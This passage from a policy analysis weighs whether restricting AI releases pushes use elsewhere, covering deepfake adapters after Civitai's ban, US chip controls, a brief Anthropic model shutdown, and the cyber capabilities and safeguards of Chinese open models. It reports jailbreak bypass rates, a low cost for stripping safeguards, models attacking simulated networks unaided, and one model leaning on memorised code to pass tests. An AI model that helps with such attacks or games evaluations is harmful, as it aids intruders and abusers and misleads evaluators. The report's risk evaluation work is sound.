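4chan may have been more harmful than MrDeepfakes in one respect, because it lets users target anyone, while MrDeepfakes allowed only celebrities. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts on 4chan's request board and found that 86 percent asked for deepfakes. Most seemed to concern private people, often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found that 56 percent of the fake images and videos on that board depicted people who were not celebrities, compared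 with under 5 percent in earlier research. Cui, Wu and Zhang describe this as a shift in who is targeted, but much of the difference could come from comparing a site that banned private targets with one that did not. If people who used to make fakes of celebrities began making them of people they knew after moving to 4chan, k was above 1, but nobody has followed individual users to find out.

### Surviving, findable and new

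A deleted file can survive in a copy that is hard to find. Before the ban, someone could type an actress's name into Civitai, look at sample pictures and download the adapter. The same search on Hugging Face would find nothing, because the copy had a meaningless name. To get it, a user had to know about the archivists' separate website. That extra step deters casual users, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts removals generally will.

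The effort of finding a copy matters as much as the number of copies, as an invented example shows. Suppose a site deletes 1,000 models with 400,000 downloads a year, and archivists save the 100 most popular, which are 10 percent of the files but accounted for 40 percent of the downloads. If half of the people who wanted those models find them again, there are 80,000 downloads a year and d is 0.2. If only a tenth find them, there are 16,000 and d is 0.04.

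Forums and guides reduce that effort. Cui and colleagues found that users of 4chan's request board shared thousands of fine-tuned models, overwhelmingly of female celebrities, and that these were hard to remove permanently from the internet. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, cites an online guide to finding deleted Civitai models. If most users of a forum depended on one archive, closing it could restrict access more than deleting thousands of individual copies, at least until someone built another.

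Newcomers often need help as well as files. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied 282,154 comments in 4chan threads from June to November 2025. In 56 percent of the cases where someone began making fake images, they found a link to users who wrote guides and answered questions. People in these threads also shared 156 adapters for depicting 141 female celebrities, so adapters of real people were still circulating after Civitai's ban. The data begin after the ban, so they cannot show whether sharing on the forum had increased.

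New adapters matter more as time passes. An adapter works only with a compatible image model, so an archive of old ones becomes less useful as people move to newer models. When the image model Flux came out in August 2024, uploads of celebrity adapters to Civitai jumped, partly because people were making new ones for it. Making an adapter takes as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer, so a skilled user can quickly replace a lost one. But Civitai had also given adapter makers an audience, and there is no count of how many kept making adapters without it.

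By 2026, users could also get around Civitai's ban on adapters for particular people by switching to newer open models, which can edit or animate a single photograph without an adapter. Cui and colleagues attribute 66.5 percent of the videos on the 4chan board to Wan, a family of open video models. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) describes tests by AI Forensics in which seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nudes without any need to bypass a safeguard. Closed models can be misused in the same way. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people made 3 million sexualised images with xAI's Grok in 11 days.

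## Restrictions on AI chips and hosted models since 2022

A frontier model is far harder to make than an adapter for deepfakes, so a restriction on frontier AI could be harder to get around. Two US actions have tested this. Since October 2022 the United States has limited which AI chips China can buy, and in June 2026 it led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models for about three weeks.

The first measure restricted an input to AI models, and the second restricted models whose weights Anthropic had never published. Neither banned open-weight releases, but they are the closest things to natural experiments on frontier AI. A third case, the declining use of Meta's Llama models, involved no American restriction.

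### Did chip controls push China towards open models?

The Commerce Department's rules of 7 October 2022 restricted China's access to advanced chips, the equipment for making them and related technical support. The department extended the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these measures made open models more attractive to Chinese developers. Developers who cannot count on foreign chips or a foreign company's API have more reason to want a model that runs anywhere and works on weaker hardware. If the measures did make open models more attractive, restricting access to chips increased open-weight activity in China.

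The researchers counted "forks" on GitHub, which are copies of a project that developers make to work on themselves. They covered the five weeks on either side of four events: the three rounds of export controls and the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. They separated projects related to large language models (LLMs) from others, and Chinese developers from American ones. Compared with the week before each event, weekly forks of the average LLM project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American developers. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited computing power.

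The estimate depends on knowing which forks came from China. The researchers inferred this from the time of day, assigning forks made before 18:00 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub records events in Universal Time. Unless the researchers converted the hours, their Chinese series runs from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing and also includes the working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. A surge of interest in Bangalore or Berlin would then look like a Chinese reaction to American policy.

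The timing of the events also makes the results harder to interpret. The week before 7 October 2022 was China's National Day holiday, so forks would have risen the following week anyway as people returned to work. Jin and colleagues also compare LLM projects with other projects, which should remove some of this effect, but it removes all of it only if the holiday reduced forks by the same number for both kinds of project. DeepSeek published its V3 model on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of the last event, and a popular release attracts forks regardless of export controls.

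China had other reasons to favour open models. Its government had promoted open-source software in the Five-Year Plan that began in 2021, before the first broad chip controls. Publishing weights is also a cheap way for a little-known company to win users from OpenAI or Google. Either motive could explain why the Chinese start-ups Z.ai and Moonshot moved towards more open releases.

Jin and colleagues also found that after 2022 China gained on the United States in research on getting more out of limited hardware, such as compressing models or running them on phones. But they measured this by subtracting the number of American papers from the number of Chinese ones, and Chinese researchers were publishing more on everything, which would also widen the gap. DeepSeek's choice of hardware is a more direct sign of adaptation. It built V3 and R1 with the H800, which NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese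 market to comply with the American rules.

The researchers describe their results only as "consistent with" a response to the controls, which is about as much as the results support. The results also provide little evidence about the supply of models, because many of the projects that Chinese developers copied were American, and a fork of Llama adds no new model unless someone develops it further.

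### The computing power that Chinese developers lack

Chip controls may have made Chinese developers keener on open models but less able to train good ones. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres from satellite images. The number and size of a building's cooling units indicate how much heat it can remove, and so how much power its chips can draw. By matching the buildings with Huawei's chip sales, they concluded that the site was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

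A 910C does about three-quarters of the work of NVIDIA's H100, a common unit for comparing chips. The whole site therefore has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Of the other leading Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current computing power.

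Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag to American export controls. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as NVIDIA, and they think the controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030.

Lower spending also explains much of the gap in computing between Chinese and American companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make computing about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, which spent around a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. At that price, they could buy 16 percent as much computing as American companies. Without the price increase they could buy 25 percent as much, so on these figures low spending matters more than the controls. The two effects are hard to separate, because Chinese companies might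 spend more if they could buy the best chips. But Brookings also cites limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

Some of the computing that the restrictions suppressed has moved abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post estimate that Chinese users have remote access in 2026 to foreign cloud computing equal to a million H100s, and will have access to the equivalent of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. This is displacement, but to data centres where a foreign operator could cut off the customer.

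The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from training very large models, but may have delayed them. In July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. AI Futures Project expects Chinese developers to stay three to six months behind American ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could reach nine months and attributes it partly to a crackdown on distillation.

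Once a Chinese laboratory has published a model, the laboratory's chip shortage hardly limits how many people can use it. Bresnick (2026) observes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

### The shutdown of Fable 5

The June 2026 shutdown is a test of how quickly users switch. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because of a Commerce Department licensing order. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the order covered even foreign nationals living in the United States, and that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The department lifted the order on 1 July, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 3 July. Its older Claude models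 remained available throughout.

Z.ai announced a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June and published the weights the next day. Many journalists presented the release and the American restrictions as one story, in which the American government held back its own companies and a Chinese rival took their customers.

The best public usage data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send work to many companies' models. It measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) used OpenRouter's daily records to calculate each developer's share of the tokens in users' prompts:

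| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June | Change from second week to fourth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
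| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the 3.1 percentage points that Anthropic lost after its peak, but the timing of GLM's growth fits the launch of GLM-5.2 better than the shutdown of Fable 5. Fable 5 disappeared on a Friday, and GLM-5.2 arrived the following Tuesday. In between, users could have turned to the previous version, GLM-5.1, which had been handling about 63 billion tokens a day. Its traffic instead fell to 42 billion on Saturday and 36 billion on Sunday, and reached only 50 billion on Monday. GLM traffic then jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced the new model, and to 600 billion on Wednesday. Three days is a short time, however, and some teams may have spent them looking for a replacement.

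The other companies' losses also suggest that GLM gained share through a successful launch. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that the American order did not affect, lost 4.3 points over the same two weeks, more than Anthropic did. If GLM had won its 6.7 percent share from all its competitors in proportion to their size, it would have taken 1.4 points from Anthropic even without a shutdown. GLM's share in early June was nearly 2 percent (63 billion tokens a day), not zero, so its true gain was closer to 5 points.

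Total traffic on OpenRouter was growing, so volumes matter as well as shares. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7 percent share, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion prompt tokens in the last week of June, rather than 5.6 trillion. GLM's weekly traffic had grown by about 1.9 trillion tokens since early June, so even if the whole shortfall had gone to GLM, it would account for only about half of that growth. The shortfall could understate the suppressed activity, because Fable 5 was on sale for only three days and its use might have kept growing. But Anthropic handled more tokens at the end of June than in the first week of the month, before Fable 5 existed.

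None of this gives a value for the displacement share, d. People who lost Fable 5 could go back to an older Claude model, and the table cannot show that switch because both models belong to Anthropic.

### Chinese models were already gaining

American companies had been moving to Chinese models for months. According to Quartz (2026), Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter rose from 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025 to more than 30 percent in every week from 8 February 2026, peaking at 46 percent. OpenRouter's data specialist pointed to the models' prices, which were 60 to 90 percent lower than those of the leading American models.

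New models also regularly change the rankings on OpenRouter. According to the venture investor Tunguz, DeepSeek lost its early lead among open models to MiniMax and Kimi, and later launches by Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent changed the order again. GLM-5.2 was well placed to do the same. The software developer Willison noted that it led the open models on an independent index and that nine providers already offered it through OpenRouter.

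Chinese models did not lose ground when Fable 5 returned, though some loss would be expected if the shutdown had caused a temporary switch. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites an estimate of 63 percent for the first week of July and a Bloomberg figure of about 60 percent later in the month. Fortune (2026) reported 57 percent for one week in July. These figures fit a lasting switch caused by the shutdown, but they fit the earlier trend at least as well. Users also did not get quite the same product back, because Fable 5 returned with a weekly usage cap and automatically handed coding and debugging tasks to an older model, according to *Quantitative Analysis*.

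OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they use a marketplace that makes it easy to switch between competing models. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) notes that its figures exclude requests sent directly to a developer's own API, and that tokens do not measure users or spending. In August, Fortune (2026) reported data from the payments company Ramp showing that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated American businesses' AI purchases. The share of AI-buying businesses that paid for platforms serving open and Chinese models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July. The move to Chinese models is real, but OpenRouter's figures greatly exaggerate its size in the wider market.

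The June shutdown also displaced different users than an open-weight ban would. Fable 5's users lost a hosted model that Anthropic could monitor, and those who chose GLM-5.2 moved to a model whose weights anyone can download. A ban on publishing American weights could instead push some people towards hosted models.

### The decline of Llama

A company can also choose to stop publishing weights, which would affect its users much as a ban would. Meta's Llama would be the most informative case because it was the leading Western family of open models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that American companies like Meta pioneered open release and that Chinese companies like Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in it.

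*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) tracked the change in science. Software searched 21 million articles and identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model for research, rather than just mentioning one or using it to polish the text. Dunivin focuses on papers that use a single model family, because their authors had to choose one. Llama's share of these papers fell from 12.0 percent in 2025 to 8.6 percent in the first half of 2026, while Alibaba's Qwen reached 22.0 percent. In papers that use several families, Llama fell from 58.7 percent in 2024 to 41.3 percent in 2026, while Qwen reached 62.1 percent.

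Some of Llama's users surely moved to Qwen, but Llama's share of the single-family papers fell by only 3.4 points, so most of Qwen's 22-point gain must have come from elsewhere. The share of OpenAI's GPT models fell much further, from 80.9 percent in 2023 to 44.2 percent.

Much of Qwen's growth also came from researchers in China. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimates that among papers that used only one model family in 2026, 37.1 percent of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2 percent of those with no visible link to China. In the second group, 18.5 percent used other open models. As Chinese institutions publish more of the world's AI research, Qwen's share can rise and Llama's can fall even if no researcher switches models.

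Jin and colleagues, by contrast, found that Chinese and American researchers engaged with Chinese open models at similar rates. They searched for model names in titles and abstracts, so a paper that tests Qwen alongside five other models counts as much as one that relies on Qwen. Dunivin's measure is better evidence of what researchers choose when they need only one model.

Llama's decline is weak evidence about withdrawal for two further reasons. Keeping a new model private does not remove earlier ones, so researchers could still download Llama 4, which Meta had published in April 2025. Scientific papers also take months to write, so many from early 2026 report work done in 2025, before anything Meta decided in 2026 could affect it. The decline may mostly be what happens to any open model as it ages and competitors publish newer ones.

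### New users and new models

A company that switches from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 does not create a new model. But if a restriction leads a laboratory to train and publish a model it would not otherwise have made, anyone can copy it from then on, including people the restriction never affected.

The June shutdown almost certainly did not prompt Z.ai to build GLM-5.2. Z.ai published the model five days after the Commerce Department's order, so it must have trained it beforehand. *Quantitative Analysis* mentions other products from those weeks. Sakana launched a small model that coordinates other models, and OpenRouter began selling combinations of models that it advertised as matching Fable 5 at half the price. A company could perhaps assemble such products in three weeks because they rely on existing models. The Chinese company 360 also launched a system that its founder called China's version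 of Mythos, but nothing indicates that 360 built it because of the order. The extra attention may have helped Z.ai pay for its next model, which would be a slower and less visible form of displacement.

Chip controls have lasted four years, long enough for developers to respond to them. They probably changed how Chinese laboratories design models and limited how much they could train, and they may have made some laboratories more willing to publish weights. A ban on American open releases would not limit Chinese developers' access to chips, but it would deprive them of new American open models. Chinese developers have used such models extensively, according to Jin and colleagues, so a ban could slow some of the development that critics expect it to encourage.

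## Who would replace restricted releases, how soon, and how carefully

If American companies had to stop publishing weights, Chinese laboratories would be the most likely replacements, because they already publish the strongest open models. Government institutes and private companies have tested several of those models, and the results give direct evidence about the replacement lag, L, and the hazard ratio, k, at least for cyberattacks. There is much less evidence about biology.

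### How far open models trail closed ones

When an American laboratory keeps a frontier model closed, the lag is roughly the time until someone else publishes equally capable weights. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured this lag by comparing two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. The open models performed about as well as closed models that were four to seven months older. For open models published between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

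AISI's main test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website. A data analyst with no security training could do the easiest tasks, and the hardest required at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

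AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack without help on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model even when it was new. DeepSeek therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, but one good supplier is enough to replace a withheld model.

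AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. The simulations also lack the defenders and alarms of a real company. A model that stalls in one may have lost track of a long task rather than reached a machine it could not hack. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

Other measurements give similar results. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), combines several benchmarks. Epoch AI compares models on a general capability index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of that index for cyber skills.

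| Estimate | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry, cyber | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
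| Epoch AI, all subjects | Best open models since January 2026 | Best closed models of the time | 4 months on average |

Public benchmarks may make the lag look too short. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, so no developer could have trained on it.

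### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

AISI warned that its estimate might not hold for the next step. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and no open model had yet matched them.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not match the best closed models either. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together in July, a week after Moonshot announced it and before the company was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies mainly on ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards credit for each stage on the way to a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the last stage, which is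 making the target run code the attacker has chosen. The best closed models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven runs. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone has given it initial access.

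A few weeks later Z.ai came much closer to the April models with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August. It published the weights after about two weeks of further testing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged it comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks without human help. Vonk (2026) reports their figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 other tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent of cases and Mythos Preview in 6 percent, compared with none for GLM-5.2.

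By this comparison, the lag was between four and five months. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so tests of GLM-5.3 by others matter. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 realistic attack scenarios in an evaluation by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular first saw similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, in December 2025, which would suggest a lag of more than eight months.

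Irregular also found that memorisation can make some tests less reliable. In a separate exercise on finding flaws planted in open-source software, GLM-5.3 drew on memorised code in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs the researchers examined. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so this affects absolute scores more than comparisons between models.

Mythos Preview was no longer the best closed model by August. In Z.ai's own tests, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench and the newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0. Given six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Two congressional committees said in a joint report in November that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. That is true if GLM-5.3 is compared with Mythos Preview, but Barry estimates that the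 same Chinese model is six to seven months behind.

Z.ai told Reuters that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with more training on longer and more varied tasks. If so, the company took two months to move from the level of February's closed models to roughly that of April's, without training a new base model. A laboratory with a strong base model can apparently respond quickly, even if it lacks the chips to train a new one from scratch.

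### Restricting a model that others already match

These lags apply only to frontier weights that nobody else has published. American companies currently keep such models closed, and the open models they release are often no better than Chinese ones. If a rule stopped those releases, most users could immediately switch to a Chinese model.

OpenAI's gpt-oss, published on 5 August 2025, is a good example. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking later that year, it reported scores for gpt-oss and for an earlier DeepSeek model on the same tests. These are five of the eight:

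| Test | DeepSeek R1-0528 (May 2025) | gpt-oss (August 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 36.0 | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 35.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 44.6 | 42.6 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 81.3 | 71.2 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 87.6 | 82.3 | 93.1 |

For ordinary work, L would have been zero, because the DeepSeek model was already ahead of gpt-oss on all six tests outside cybersecurity, though sometimes by very little. Alibaba had also published a Qwen model eleven days before gpt-oss was released. That model scores higher than gpt-oss on Epoch AI's index, 145.8 to 140.8, although the margins of error overlap.

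The lag would have been longer for cyberattacks. gpt-oss beat the DeepSeek model on both cyber tests, and three months later Kimi K2 Thinking had overtaken it on only one. A model can be easy to replace in general and still be the best available for one dangerous purpose, so a regulator would have to measure the lag separately for each danger.

If a rule had stopped an American company from publishing weights as capable as Mythos Preview in April 2026, attackers would have waited until about the end of August for GLM-5.3. Over two years, that five-month wait would prevent about 21 percent of the use that would otherwise have occurred, even if everyone then switched to the substitute. The first months may also matter more than later ones, because defenders can use them to repair software. According to Fasano and colleagues, the organisations to which Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview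 found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

### What Chinese developers do about safety

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when given ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building a working attack but state no wish to harm anyone. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models.

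The nonprofit SaferAI got a worse result. TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. The most likely explanation for the difference from CAISI's first result is wording, since GLM-5.2 seems to react to stated bad intentions, which an attacker can leave out, rather than to the task itself.

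Newer models were no stricter. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the offensive tasks that UK AISI and CAISI gave it, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their usual protections.

Most of these comparisons are with American models that run on the developer's servers, behind filters. They are appropriate for a user who switches from Claude to GLM, as some may have done during the June shutdown. But they overestimate k for a ban on American open weights, because users of those models can also run them without filters. The evaluations include no refusal rates for gpt-oss or any other American open model, so the k that matters most for such a ban is unmeasured.

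OpenAI tested how gpt-oss would stand up to tampering before it published the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises the results for biology. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model in the comparison. The top models, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add to what people can do with biology, and went ahead. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 performed about as well as gpt-oss, so someone with harmful plans would have gained or lost little by switching among them.

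OpenAI's testing was more careful than anything Z.ai disclosed for GLM-5.2, which came with no published safety framework. The testing mainly helped OpenAI decide whether to publish the weights, and did not make them harmless. A developer that tests for tampering can at least find out that it should keep a model closed.

Z.ai's practice is also changing. It delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while selected partners tried the model, and it reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying open weights before. The restriction on cyber functions could last only until the weights were published. Z.ai acknowledged that it would then have no control over how people changed or used the model,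 according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

### Does a careful developer make open weights safer?

There is a good argument that safeguards make little difference to serious attackers, who can train them away. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that developers can at most make this burdensome. At present it is not very burdensome. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, and the congressional committees put it at a few thousand dollars. Many attackers would not have to pay even that, because others have already published thousands of text models with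 the safeguards trained away.

For a criminal group or an intelligence service, k therefore depends mostly on what the model can do. In July, someone who had to use Kimi K3 instead of a frontier American model would have had a much worse tool for breaking into networks, even if it complied with every request, so k would have been below 1.

Refusals matter more for people who act on impulse or have little skill. The Civitai and Reddit bans suggest that even small obstacles stop many casual users. Removing a model's safeguards is one obstacle, and running the result is another. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter it needs 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most casual users will rely on a company that hosts the model. That company can add its own filters, so its care may matter more than the developer's. Z.ai, for instance, has safeguards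 on its own service.

This argument also has limits. If GLM-5.2 refuses only when people announce that they mean harm, its refusals stop only the clumsiest users. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task and then agreed after a few more requests. Ready-made tools also spare attackers the technical work. The House Homeland Security Committee points to break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks over a few days in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for finding security weaknesses, powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals can use such models, but not that stronger refusals would have stopped this attack or that the attacker had no other way in.

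The overall k depends on how the harm is divided between determined attackers and casual users. Suppose that determined attackers cause 80 percent of the harm from a withheld American model and are equally dangerous with its replacement, while casual users do twice as much harm with the replacement because it refuses less. Then k is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2, or 1.2, and the restriction still reduces risk unless others replace more than 83 percent of the use. If casual users cause 80 percent of the harm instead, k is 1.8 and the break-even share falls to 56 percent. The first division seems more realistic for attacks on major networks or biological weapons, and the second for harassment and petty fraud.

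### What filtering the training data could change

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data could make a developer's precautions last, because attackers can't unlock what a model never learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this is far more resistant to tampering than safeguards added later. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. One filtering method used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

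Filtering does not always work. OpenAI's researchers found the form they tried on gpt-oss ineffective, which fits with that model's high scores in biology. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics or for habits such as refusing. Whether it can work for hacking is an open question, since attacking and repairing software require largely the same knowledge, so for now filtering is more promising for biology.

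If American developers filtered successfully and Chinese developers did not, the difference in care would matter even for determined attackers. Suppose filtering halves the harm from each use of an American model, and its Chinese replacement does as much harm per use as the unfiltered version would have. Then k is 2, and banning the American model increases total risk if others replace more than half of its use. The displacement argument is therefore much stronger against a ban that covers well-filtered models than against one limited to models whose developers cannot show that filtering worked. No public test has yet established that American and Chinese models differ in this way.

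### Reliance on American models

Chinese laboratories may not be fully independent suppliers. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported, after a joint investigation, that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. The committees cite federal investigations which concluded that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American frontier models. They also say that American companies help supply Chinese models' training data.

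How much distillation has helped narrow the gap between American and Chinese models is disputed. Reuters reported in November that one American official described it as Washington's main explanation, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. A White House memorandum of 23 April argued that models distilled without permission do well on selected benchmarks but do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's cyber skills as an example.

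Z.ai says GLM-5.3 learned to find flaws by practising in controlled environments, where a computer can check whether an attack has worked. A developer can train a model this way without a stronger one to imitate. However, this is the company's own account, and it does not rule out distillation at other stages.

If the committees are right, the measured lag of four to seven months depends partly on access to American hosted models. A ban on open weights would not end that access, because the companies would still sell their closed models. Stopping the fraudulent accounts could lengthen the lag without restricting any American release. A follower that relies heavily on copying would also struggle to supply anything more dangerous than the models it copies.

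The committees found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. They do not treat American open models as part of the problem, and their first group of recommendations is about building a competitive one. A ban on American releases would work against that goal.

### Beijing could limit the supply

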